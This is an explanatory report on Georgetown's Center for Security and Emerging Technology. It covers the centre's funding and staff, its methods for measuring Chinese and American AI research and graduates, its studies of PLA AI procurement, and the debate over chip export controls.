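# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on AI, China and national security

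## What CSET is, who pays for it and how it works

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, in Washington, DC. Its staff study how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security, and much of their work concerns China. They write for officials and members of Congress rather than for academic journals. Where they can, they base their arguments on data, including counts of research papers, records of where graduates live and work, maps of the computer chip supply chain, and bid and contract notices from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CSET researchers argued early for limits on selling China the machines that make advanced chips, and several of their colleagues later took White House jobs dealing with technology and security.

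### Founding, money and leadership

CSET opened in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Georgetown University announced the new centre as the largest in the United States on AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services. Matheny argued that the centre was needed because demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply. Few in Washington saw the need. Helen Toner, a member of the founding staff, recalled that people wondered whether "a whole organization" meant four people, in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, a late 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China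 and technology.

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, and they bear on what CSET has since written about China. The foundation thought that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority. A country that is ahead can still suffer accidents, as well as what Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, called emergent effects, which are outcomes produced by a whole system rather than by any one part of it, such as the slide into the First World War. An AI arms race would be another example. The foundation feared that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse, and it wanted policymakers to hear from advisers who took those risks seriously.

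The same write-up lists several reservations. Useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give, and the risks of advanced AI were speculative in 2019, so the grant might have come too early. CSET might also prompt regulation before anyone knew how to regulate, by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. The case for the grant also depended heavily on Matheny, and the foundation would need to reconsider its support if he left.

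He left for the White House in early 2021. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million that January, and in August it recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. CSET reported the increase as $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 as more than $100 million. It then had over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Dewey Murdick, the original head of data science, was by then the director. He said the first grant "was basically a risk" and the new one a validation, according to Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

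Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, succeeding Murdick. She was still interim when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026, but by July CSET's *Our Team* page listed her as executive director. She worked at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET, and many people in the technology industry know her mainly as a former OpenAI board member.

### Teams and working method

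CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the work of seven research teams.

| Team | Main work in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Applications | Military uses of AI in the United States and China, including a study of nearly 3,000 PLA contract awards |
| CyberAI | AI and cybersecurity; open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |
| Biotech | Biological threats, biosecurity policy and the health benefits of publicly funded research |
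| Data | Public datasets and interactive tools |
| Governance | AI legislation and comparisons of US, European and Chinese approaches |
| Workforce | Where AI and cybersecurity workers train and where employers need them |
| Peer Watch | China's technology transfer programmes and its pursuit of artificial general intelligence |

Toner set four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology sectors, the responsible use of AI in US national security work, the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems, and Project ATLAS. The project will use language models to sort the world's scientific literature and identify new areas of activity.

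The PLA contract study is a good example of how the centre works. It drew on thousands of records in Chinese, too many for a few analysts to read closely. The data team used language models to extract the relevant details, checked the results, and tested when a cheap model was good enough. The team works in the same building as translators, China specialists and people who once did similar work in secret, including the lead analyst, William Hannas, previously a senior China science and technology analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency. Much of the work is dull but necessary for accurate figures. One example that Toner gave ChinaTalk is entity resolution, which means recognising that "Google London" and "DeepMind" both refer to Google. If analysts get this wrong, every count by company or university is wrong too.

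CSET publishes some of its data on a website, the Emerging Technology Observatory. Its Map of Science groups research papers into clusters by subject, and its Supply Chain Explorer shows the steps of chipmaking and which countries are strong in each. In 2024, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the centre added PARAT, which tracks private companies' AI activity, and AGORA, a collection of AI laws and standards.

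Besides publishing research, CSET staff seek out the officials who need it, brief them and work with congressional teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering limits on American investment in Chinese technology, CSET researchers asked officials how they would enforce such limits and whether they had the data to do it. Toner says some officials value CSET's work simply because it is public. They can pass on a link, while a classified report is hard to share.

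According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the centre does not lobby or advocate for policies, though its authors may assess which actions would serve security. In practice, such assessments can be hard to distinguish from advocacy. CSET's *Saif Khan* page, on a former research fellow, includes a December 2019 memo on preserving the American and allied lead in AI chips. The memo identified points where governments could limit China's access to chipmaking technology, which a reader could fairly call a recommendation.

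The evidence for CSET's claims about China and AI varies considerably in quality. Statistics on papers and graduates are broad but depend on whom the analyst counts. Supply-chain maps and purchasing records are more direct evidence, though a contract shows only what an army ordered and not whether it works. Workshops and policy arguments address questions that no dataset covers, so the reader has to rely on the judgement of the people involved.

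### Export controls, AI chips and military-civil fusion

An export control is a government rule that requires a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the relevant controls. An end-user control depends on who the buyer is, for instance a company on a government blacklist, while a feature-based control depends on what the product can do, whoever buys it.

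AI chips are processors specialised for training or running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells. Developers of the most advanced models use very large numbers of them in data centres. The machines that make chips have a separate supply chain, but the two products are easy to confuse in political debate. Toner drew the distinction in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. She judges any export control by what the buyer will do instead. A ban on selling light bulbs to a country would achieve nothing, because it could buy them anywhere. But a single Dutch company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and mostly American firms supply the software for designing chips. Analysts call such points in a supply chain chokepoints. A government that controls one can slow China's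 efforts to build its own chip industry, which keeps Chinese buyers dependent on American chips.

CSET's early research focused on this equipment. Toner thinks the case for restricting the chips themselves, as the United States did in October 2022, is more complicated and involves more trade-offs.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. It matters for export controls because a private software company or university laboratory may also work for the PLA, so a licensing officer cannot assume that a chip sold to a civilian customer will stay in civilian use.

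### From CSET into government, and back

In January 2021 President-elect Biden chose Tarun Chhabra, a CSET senior fellow, as senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military policy. Matheny followed in March. MeriTalk's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles* lists his posts: deputy assistant to the president, coordinator for technology at the council, and deputy director for national security at the White House science office. He hired Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, and stayed until June 2022. He now runs the RAND Corporation, a much larger research organisation. Khan, whose CSET papers dealt with chips and export controls, also joined the council's staff during the Biden years. According to IFP's *Saif Khan*, a page from the think tank where he now works,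 he later became principal adviser on AI to the Commerce Secretary, whose department writes the export rules.

These careers are good evidence of access but weaker evidence that CSET's research changed any particular decision, because some of these people had worked in government before they joined. Chhabra had served on President Obama's National Security Council staff and Matheny had held senior intelligence posts, and both worked at CSET between periods in government.

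People have also moved the other way. In October 2025 CSET created an advisory board with six founding members. They include Alan Estevez, who led the Bureau of Industry and Security as under secretary of commerce and now advises companies on export controls and other matters. Another member, Joel Meyer, heads business with civilian federal agencies at the AI developer Anthropic. Chhabra also works at Anthropic, where he is in charge of national security policy, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*.

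### The dispute over funders

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023), Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. CSET hosted some of them, and Bordelon described the centre as "funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy". Critics in the article feared that the network was pushing Congress to focus on speculative dangers, such as AI that threatens human survival, rather than present harms such as bias and misinformation.

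They also saw a financial interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Some members of the network favoured a licensing system for advanced AI, which might protect both companies from smaller rivals. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the grants to CSET, sat on Anthropic's board.

Those named rejected the charge. Tessa Baker of CSET said Open Philanthropy was the centre's largest donor but CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. She added that some of its researchers stressed present-day harms. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director and a former CSET researcher, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. RAND's spokesman said its rules prevent funders from influencing results. Open Philanthropy's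 spokesman, Mike Levine, said many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe and Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. He also said rules for the most advanced models would cost the big companies most.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) extended the accusation to chip policy. It reported that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan then helped design the limits on chip exports, a policy that Anthropic later supported. Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from the president and senior White House officials. Senator Ted Cruz,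 a Republican, had complained in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies shape policy from inside.

The financial version of this story is a weak account of CSET. CSET's memo on chip chokepoints dates from December 2019, before Anthropic existed. Bordelon's evidence of people promoting licences concerns RAND, including Matheny after he had moved there, not CSET. The centre's output also does not look like the work of people preoccupied with AI catastrophe. Toner, who comes from the AI safety community, told ChinaTalk that most of her colleagues are not "AGI-pilled", meaning they are not persuaded that human-level AI is close and changes everything. In 2025 CSET held a symposium called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, even though a CSET funder had warned against chasing superiority.

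Open Philanthropy is more likely to have influenced CSET through its choice of people. It backed Matheny partly because he shared its outlook, and Toner came from its staff. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thinks CSET exists only because funders trusted Matheny enough to care about competition with China. A foundation has less need to edit a center's reports if it has picked the founders. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

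Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET from 2019 and 2021 come to about $102 million. It is the only donor above $10 million on CSET's cumulative donor list, which gives ranges instead of exact sums. The other donors' ranges add up to between $8 million and $66 million. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied at least three-fifths of CSET's money and possibly more than nine-tenths.

The 2025 donor list looks quite different. CSET names Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as giving $1 million or more each. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and three foundations gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defence contractors Leidos and Forterra gave less than $100,000 each, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is on the list.

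CSET may still have been spending Open Philanthropy's money in 2025, because the list covers only gifts made that year and CSET expected the 2021 grant to last through it. Other grants also span calendar years. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* record, for example, shows $275,000 awarded in October 2024 for the following twelve months. The 2025 ranges add up to a minimum of about $2.4 million in new gifts, while Open Philanthropy's grants average more than $14 million a year over 2019 to 2025. Unless Falls and Google.org gave far more than the minimum for their bracket, the new donors had not yet replaced Open Philanthropy's funding.

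Nvidia loses sales when Washington tightens chip controls, though its gift of under $15,000 is small for a centre this size. Google.org's gift deserves more attention, since Google develops advanced AI models and designs its own AI chips, and CSET's researchers write about both. CSET requires staff to declare outside interests and may remove them from projects where they have a conflict, but it does not publish the register of those interests, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the rule.

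## Counting research papers and graduates

To compare Chinese and American AI research, CSET first had to decide which papers were about AI. The usual method is to search titles and abstracts for phrases such as "neural network". When CSET tried this with 100 search terms, it found only 43% of the AI papers in a test set (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020, *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*). The field's vocabulary also changes quickly, so a list that CSET drew up in 2019 worked best on papers from that year and steadily worse on older ones.

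### How CSET decides that a paper is about AI

The alternative relies on researchers' own judgement. Scientists who post papers on arXiv, a free online repository, choose subject tags for them, and editors review the tags. Dunham and colleagues counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. Of about 1.06 million papers from 2010 to 2019, 107,380 qualified. They used the rest as examples of papers that are not about AI.

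The team used four-fifths of these papers for training and kept some back for testing. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific writing, turned each title and abstract into a string of numbers, and a classifier learned which patterns in the numbers matched the six tags. The classifier then labels new papers as AI or not AI. The team also trained a separate classifier for each of several subjects. Those for language processing and vision did well, but the one for machine learning missed more than half of the papers in its subject.

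The main classifier had a precision of 83%, meaning that 83% of the papers it labelled AI really were AI, and a recall of 85%, meaning that it found 85% of the real AI papers. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) reported 89% precision and 87% recall for a newer version. Both measures depend on who labelled the test papers. In *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification*, Lu, Tang and Zhou (2023) reported 92% precision and 97% recall for a rival classifier built in Hangzhou, but they labelled the test papers themselves, so the scores do not show that it is better than CSET's.

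Such errors can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 AI papers. With precision of 83% and recall of 85%, the classifier finds 850 of each country's papers and wrongly adds about 174 others, for a total of 1,024, so the errors almost cancel out. But suppose precision stays the same while recall is 90% for the first country and 75% for the second, perhaps because the second country's authors write about AI in factories and hospitals, using words that are rare in the training papers. The totals become about 1,084 and 904, and the first country appears to lead by 20%, although both published the same number of papers.

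Precision can also fall when the classifier is applied to a broader collection. About one in ten of the training papers was about AI. If the share were one in twenty and the classifier wrongly accepted non-AI papers at the same rate, its precision would drop from 83% to about 70%. The drop might be smaller, since a paper on soil bacteria is easier to reject than one on statistics. Dunham and colleagues could not measure the drop because they had no labelled papers in Web of Science, the commercial database they wanted to search. Instead, they checked that the results were plausible and found, for example, that the model for the artificial intelligence tag accepted 96% of articles in the *Journal of AI Research*.

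Schoeberl and colleagues later ran a harder test on papers from leading AI conferences. The newer classifier recognised 81% of them as AI research, compared with 50% for a keyword search. It was right to reject at least one of the others, which measured trade on Silk Road, an online black market, and had little to do with AI.

### The Map of Science and Project ATLAS

The classifier cannot show officials which topics within AI are growing, so CSET built the Map of Science, which it launched in October 2021. An algorithm groups papers that cite one another heavily, and the current version also considers how similar their text is. By October 2026, ETO's *Map of Science* had more than 91,000 of these clusters, which users can filter by country, subject or expected growth. A cluster may not match a field as a specialist would define it, and the map shows only the present state of the literature,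 so users cannot watch one field split into two. ETO's *Documentation* acknowledges both limits.

CSET's *Project Atlas* describes plans to extend the map with a companion map of patents, better data about papers and authors, and new methods for summarising research and predicting its growth. Google.org is funding Project ATLAS with a $2 million award, according to CSET's *Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology Awarded $2M Google.org Funding*.

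CSET had already tried part of the approach. In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise each paper in a sentence and then decide from the summary whether the paper concerned large language models, chip design and manufacture, or neither. This saved a great deal of hand labelling. For chips, precision was 86% but recall was only 73%, so the method missed more than a quarter of the relevant papers. An analyst using it to judge China's progress in chip research would want to know whether the missed papers were disproportionately Chinese.

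### Who leads depends on the measure

China publishes more AI papers than the United States. For 2019 to 2024, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts 459,932 English-language papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution and 261,681 with at least one at an American institution. The Chinese papers averaged 22 citations and the American papers 34.

Analysts usually compare quality by looking at the most cited papers or at those that selective conferences accept. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) uses the top 1% by citations. CSET later compared the top 5% and the papers at 13 leading conferences, and its *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* uses the top 10%.

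| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All English-language AI papers, 2019–2024 | China 25%, United States 14% | ETO |
| Top 10% by citations | China passes the United States in 2016 | CSET |
| Top 5% by citations | The two are level in 2019 | CSET |
| Top 1% by citations | China passes the United States in 2018 | Murdick and colleagues |
| 13 leading AI conferences, 2019 | United States 51%, China 31% | CSET |

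China passed the United States in the top 1% a year before it drew level in the top 5%, although one would expect it to catch up later at the higher standard. The likely reason is that CSET's analysts changed their methods between studies, which makes the dates approximate. Murdick and colleagues, for example, left out any paper with authors in both countries, whereas CSET usually credits such a paper to both.

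The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, had projected that China would not pass the United States in the top 1% until 2025, seven years later than CSET's date. Murdick and colleagues traced the difference to several technical choices. The two organisations' sets of AI papers overlapped by only 29%, and they assigned some institutions to different countries. They also treated ties differently. Many papers have the same number of citations, so the cutoff for the top 1% often falls among tied papers, and CSET included all of them.

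The overall figure also hides differences between subjects. In the top 1%, China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but by the end of 2019 it had not done so in language processing, the field that soon produced ChatGPT. Even counts within a single field can differ. For 2018 to 2022, CSET found the United States ahead in highly cited machine learning papers, while the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, found China ahead. The two used different databases, search methods and ways of dividing credit between co-authors.

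Chinese-language papers complicate the comparison. CSET's classifier works only on English text, so the centre used keywords to identify AI papers in Chinese, many of which came from China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large Chinese database. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that including CNKI can change the count. When Schoeberl and colleagues tried four methods on the same collection, China's share of AI papers ranged from 35% to 44%. The English-only classifier gave 38%, and the keyword search, which covered both languages, gave 44%. The American share stayed at 13% or 14%.

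CNKI is not among the six sources that Aiken and colleagues listed in 2024. Our World in Data, which republishes CSET's numbers, described them in *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) as covering English and Chinese. Six months later, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covered only papers with an English title or abstract, and Our World in Data warned that many Chinese journals were missing. A reader who compared the two charts could mistake the change in coverage for a change in Chinese research.

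Counts from outside CSET also put China first, but by very different margins. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) identifies AI papers within computer science using a list of some 15,000 topics, and gives China 17.8% of the 2024 total and the United States 7.3%. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) splits credit for each paper among its authors and gives China nearly 36% for 2025.

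Both studies use the OpenAlex database, so the gap between 18% and 36% comes mostly from how the analysts used it. Missing addresses are probably the biggest reason. Stanford could not assign 39% of papers to any country but kept them in the total, while Hung's shares cover only papers with a known institution, about half of the total. Leaving out Stanford's unassigned papers raises China's share to about 29%. China's lead in volume is a safe conclusion, but any percentage should be reported with the method used to calculate it.

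### What paper counts leave out

CSET warns that research output is not the same as technology leadership. Papers are a particularly poor guide to the most advanced AI systems, because companies build nearly all of these systems and publish less and less about how they do it. Stanford HAI counted 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from a university. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their leading models or the data used to train them.

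ETO's ranking of companies by AI papers shows how misleading such counts can be. State Grid, China's electricity network operator, published 1,834 AI papers from 2019 to 2024, more than Meta or Nvidia. OpenAI is not in the top ten, though it released more notable models in 2025 than any other organisation. The United States leads China in notable models by 50 to 30, or by 59 to 35 in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter. Lists of notable models are also imperfect, because researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, choose the entries by hand, but the lists do count existing systems. Paper counts don't measure how well a system works, how many people use it, or whether an army has bought it.

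### Foreign graduates and the visa debate

CSET has also compared how many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) China and the United States award. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), by Remco Zwetsloot, now Horizon's director, and five colleagues, projected from enrolment that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025 and American universities about 40,000. Excluding foreign students at American universities, China's lead would be more than three to one. These figures are forecasts, not counts of people who graduated in 2025.

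The three-to-one figure excludes foreign students, so it is alarming only if they leave the United States after graduating. In *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022), Jack Corrigan, James Dunham and Zwetsloot used a federal survey of people with doctorates and found that most stay. About 77% of the foreign students who earned STEM doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the country in early 2017. The rate was about 90% for Chinese graduates and 87% for Indians. Most of the graduates excluded from the three-to-one comparison were therefore adding to the American workforce.

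The survey is a limited guide to current policy. Its most recent graduates had finished less than about two years earlier, too recently to tell where they would settle, and all of them had studied under older visa rules. A stay rate also doesn't count people who never come, so the United States could keep nine in ten of its Chinese graduates and still end up with far fewer of them. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the latest year.

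A proclamation that President Trump issued in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. The government published no list of those institutions, so Zwetsloot, Emily Weinstein and Ryan Fedasiuk had to estimate which universities the proclamation would cover. In *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021), they concluded that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Applying the 90% stay rate to that number would not give a sound estimate of America's loss, because the rate covers only people who completed doctorates, and many of the students in the estimate would have come for master's degrees.

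These studies gave useful numbers to people who want to keep more foreign graduates, but it is hard to show that they changed policy. The clearest record of CSET's part in the recent debate is its 2025 annual report, in which CSET says it responded to a Trump administration request for information on high-skilled immigration. CSET does not claim there that its response had any effect, though it does credit its work on Chinese military contracts with informing congressional oversight of chip exports.

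Despite CSET's evidence on stay rates, policy has mostly moved towards tighter limits. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. Officials said the next month that the payment did not apply to people already in the country who were changing their status, which spared many foreign graduates of American universities. A rule that took effect in February 2026 weighted the H-1B lottery towards higher-paid jobs, which puts people starting their careers at a disadvantage.

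CSET's newer workforce tool, PATHWISE, shows where the United States trains AI and cybersecurity workers and where employers want them. In June 2026 the centre added a method for separating the people who develop AI from the much larger group whose jobs merely involve it, according to CSET's *Reports* page. This helps a state or a college plan its courses, but it does not settle how many foreign graduates the country should admit.

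### The warning about technology transfer

While some CSET researchers showed the value of foreign graduates, others warned about the knowledge that might go back to China. In *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology*, Hannas and Chang (2019) describe a Chinese system for acquiring foreign knowledge by legal means, illegal means and many in the grey area between. Chinese programmes recruit scientists abroad, some of whom keep their foreign posts. William Hannas raised the same concern in July 2025 at a Senate committee hearing on protecting small businesses from Chinese technology transfer and espionage.

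The two bodies of work measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A stay rate records only where people live. A Chinese-born engineer who settles in Ohio and advises a laboratory in Shanghai counts as a success in the stay-rate study and as a possible channel in Hannas's account. A high stay rate therefore does not rule out the transfers he warns about. His evidence also does not show that most Chinese students pass on anything they should not, because a list of channels does not measure what share of students use them.

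Counts of joint papers are also hard to interpret. According to CSET, 28% of highly cited AI papers with an American author in 2021 also had a Chinese author. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, against 10% of its other papers. CSET's data don't show which side learned more from working together. Someone worried about technology transfer could cite the figures as proof of how much China gains from access to foreign scientists, but the American co-authors gained highly cited papers too.

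A conflict arises over individual visas when a strong applicant comes from a university that works for the PLA. Refusing everyone from that university would stop some harmful transfers, but it would also turn away people who, judging by past patterns, would probably have stayed. Checking applicants and research projects one by one would keep more of the benefit, but officials would need to know a good deal about Chinese laboratories, which is the kind of knowledge Hannas's team was set up to provide.

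## Chip supply chains, Chinese military purchasing and US export controls

Officials who license chip sales, like those who issue student visas, often can't tell which Chinese organisations work for the PLA. CSET's earliest argument about chips largely avoided this problem because it concerned China's ability to make advanced chips at all, whoever might use them.

### The supply-chain argument

Saif Khan argued in two CSET papers, *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020, with Alexander Mann) and *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan should restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Training an advanced AI model takes so much calculation that developers need specialised chips; with ordinary processors or older AI chips, they would wait longer and pay far more for electricity. Only a few factories, chiefly in Taiwan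 and South Korea, can print circuits fine enough for the best AI chips. Those factories depend on machines from a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes the machines a chokepoint.

Controls on machines are also easier to enforce, because a lithography machine is enormous and needs regular servicing by its maker, while a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase. But the policy works only if all three governments take part, since a Chinese factory that can't buy an American tool may find a Japanese one that does the same job.

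People who accept this argument about the machines can still disagree about whether to sell China the chips themselves. Dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage only while Chinese companies can still buy some of them, and a complete ban would leave Chinese chipmakers with a captive market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made a similar argument, that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, according to Baptista's Reuters article *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

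The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still lag Nvidia's and that China trails in chipmaking, memory and chip tools. The commission attributes China's shortage of computing power largely to export controls on chips, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). It is harder to say how much of the lag in chipmaking comes from export controls on chipmaking machines, because China would have been slow to catch up even without them.

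### Four studies of what the PLA buys

CSET used purchasing records to find out what the PLA does with AI and where it gets its chips. The PLA publishes requests for proposal, which describe what a unit wants and invite bids, and award notices, which give the winner and often the price.

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) found 343 AI-related contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 records from 2020. Those records include more than contract awards, so dividing 343 by the total would understate AI's share of contracts. About 1.9% of public contracts awarded between April and November concerned AI or autonomy. The main uses were intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment will need repair, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for unmanned vehicles. CSET estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. This estimate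 is much less certain than the contract count because only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price.

Most of the 273 suppliers that CSET identified were private companies founded after 2010. Only 8% of the 273 were on American export control or sanctions lists.

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) identified 97 AI chips in 24 public Chinese military contracts from 2020. Nearly all were designed by Nvidia, Intel, Microsemi or Xilinx, which is now part of AMD. It found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers. The sample is tiny and can't show how many chips the PLA owned, but it does show that PLA units could order American designs through ordinary suppliers. The PLA also bought finished AI systems containing American chips from Chinese companies and universities. A rule about military buyers would be even harder to apply to those chips.

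*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a much larger study published three years later, covered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, for contracts won by 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. Awards of that size pay for software, prototypes and small batches of equipment. The total is small compared with China's military budget, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

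CSET researchers searched project titles for keywords and had a language model classify each notice separately, with a person deciding where the results differed. Their definition of AI was broad, covering data processing and any hardware that might support AI, and the keywords included "data", "server" and "experiment". Some of the 2,857 contracts may therefore be for fairly ordinary computing. The total also leaves out secret purchases.

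The study's main finding is that companies that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned defence companies and military-linked universities were still most of the top contract winners, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 92 contracts and China Electronics Technology Group with 90. These totals cover only the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, because the authors did not classify the roughly 1,200 that won just one.

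The 764 contracts were also small. Where prices are known, they averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies, and private firms received only about a quarter of the money that went to the 338 repeat winners. Some of these firms are not very independent. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, used to belong to the voice-recognition company iFlytek, and iFlytek executives were behind its new owners. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden was founded by a former state aircraft designer and took money from two regional governments. Chinese civilian companies do sell AI to the PLA, which is the aim of military-civil fusion, but McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy had caused these sales.

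Universities present a similar problem. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates as low risk, won five military contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate. A visa officer or research funder who relied on that rating would not have known about this work.

The study also contains an arithmetic mistake. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study gives the increase as 16%, perhaps from dividing by the later figure instead of the earlier one. CSET's web page for the study carries no correction. The mistake understates the rise, so it does not weaken the claim that buying grew. A bigger uncertainty is whether the PLA bought more or only published more of its purchases.

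The fourth study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, rather than on awards. PLA units wanted software to track undersea objects from sonar data, predict unrest from news and social media, make and detect deepfakes, and control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The study found no requests for major weapons systems.

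Procurement requests are good evidence of what officers want, but a unit may ask for something that no supplier can build, so they are poor evidence of what the PLA can do. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which projects produced working systems. Award notices show that a project reached the contract stage, but they do not confirm delivery.

### Who can check the records

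CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* contains all 343 notices from the first study, with machine translations. It lists the supplier in 331 cases and the intended user in 232. Anyone who reads Chinese can check whether CSET was right to classify the notices as AI. The centre removed details that would reveal where it had found the notices, so outsiders could not easily collect a new sample.

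The 2026 study gives readers much less to check. Its authors quote from requests without citing them, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and they invite readers with questions to get in touch. They also did not count requests by type, since many were vague or covered several tasks. Their statement that the PLA shows a "persistent focus" on watching the seas therefore depends on their reading of documents that the public can't see.

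There may be a good reason to keep the sources secret. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that American think-tank studies had helped prompt Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese data. If researchers publish their sources, others can check the work, but the PLA can also take the sources down.

In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. He concluded that export controls had caused shortages and delays but had not stopped the PLA from getting advanced American chips. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, PLA units and academies asked for specific models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 or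 A800. This evidence supports CSET's finding that the demand is real, but it doesn't establish how large the demand is, because WireScreen, like CSET, had only the records that China made public.

### The October 2022 rules

*Silicon Twist* recommended feature-based export controls instead of end-user controls. CSET doubted that end-user controls could keep AI chips from the PLA, because chips are hard to track and a military buyer can go through many intermediaries. According to CSET's summary of the paper, feature-based controls would need support from American allies, particularly Taiwan and South Korea, where most American-designed chips are made. Ryan Fedasiuk, the lead author, told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that such rules would give the Commerce Department "much more latitude" to prevent problematic sales.

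CSET also warned that an embargo on chip exports to China would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. It treated whether the United States should try to manage the PLA's access to chips at all as an open question.

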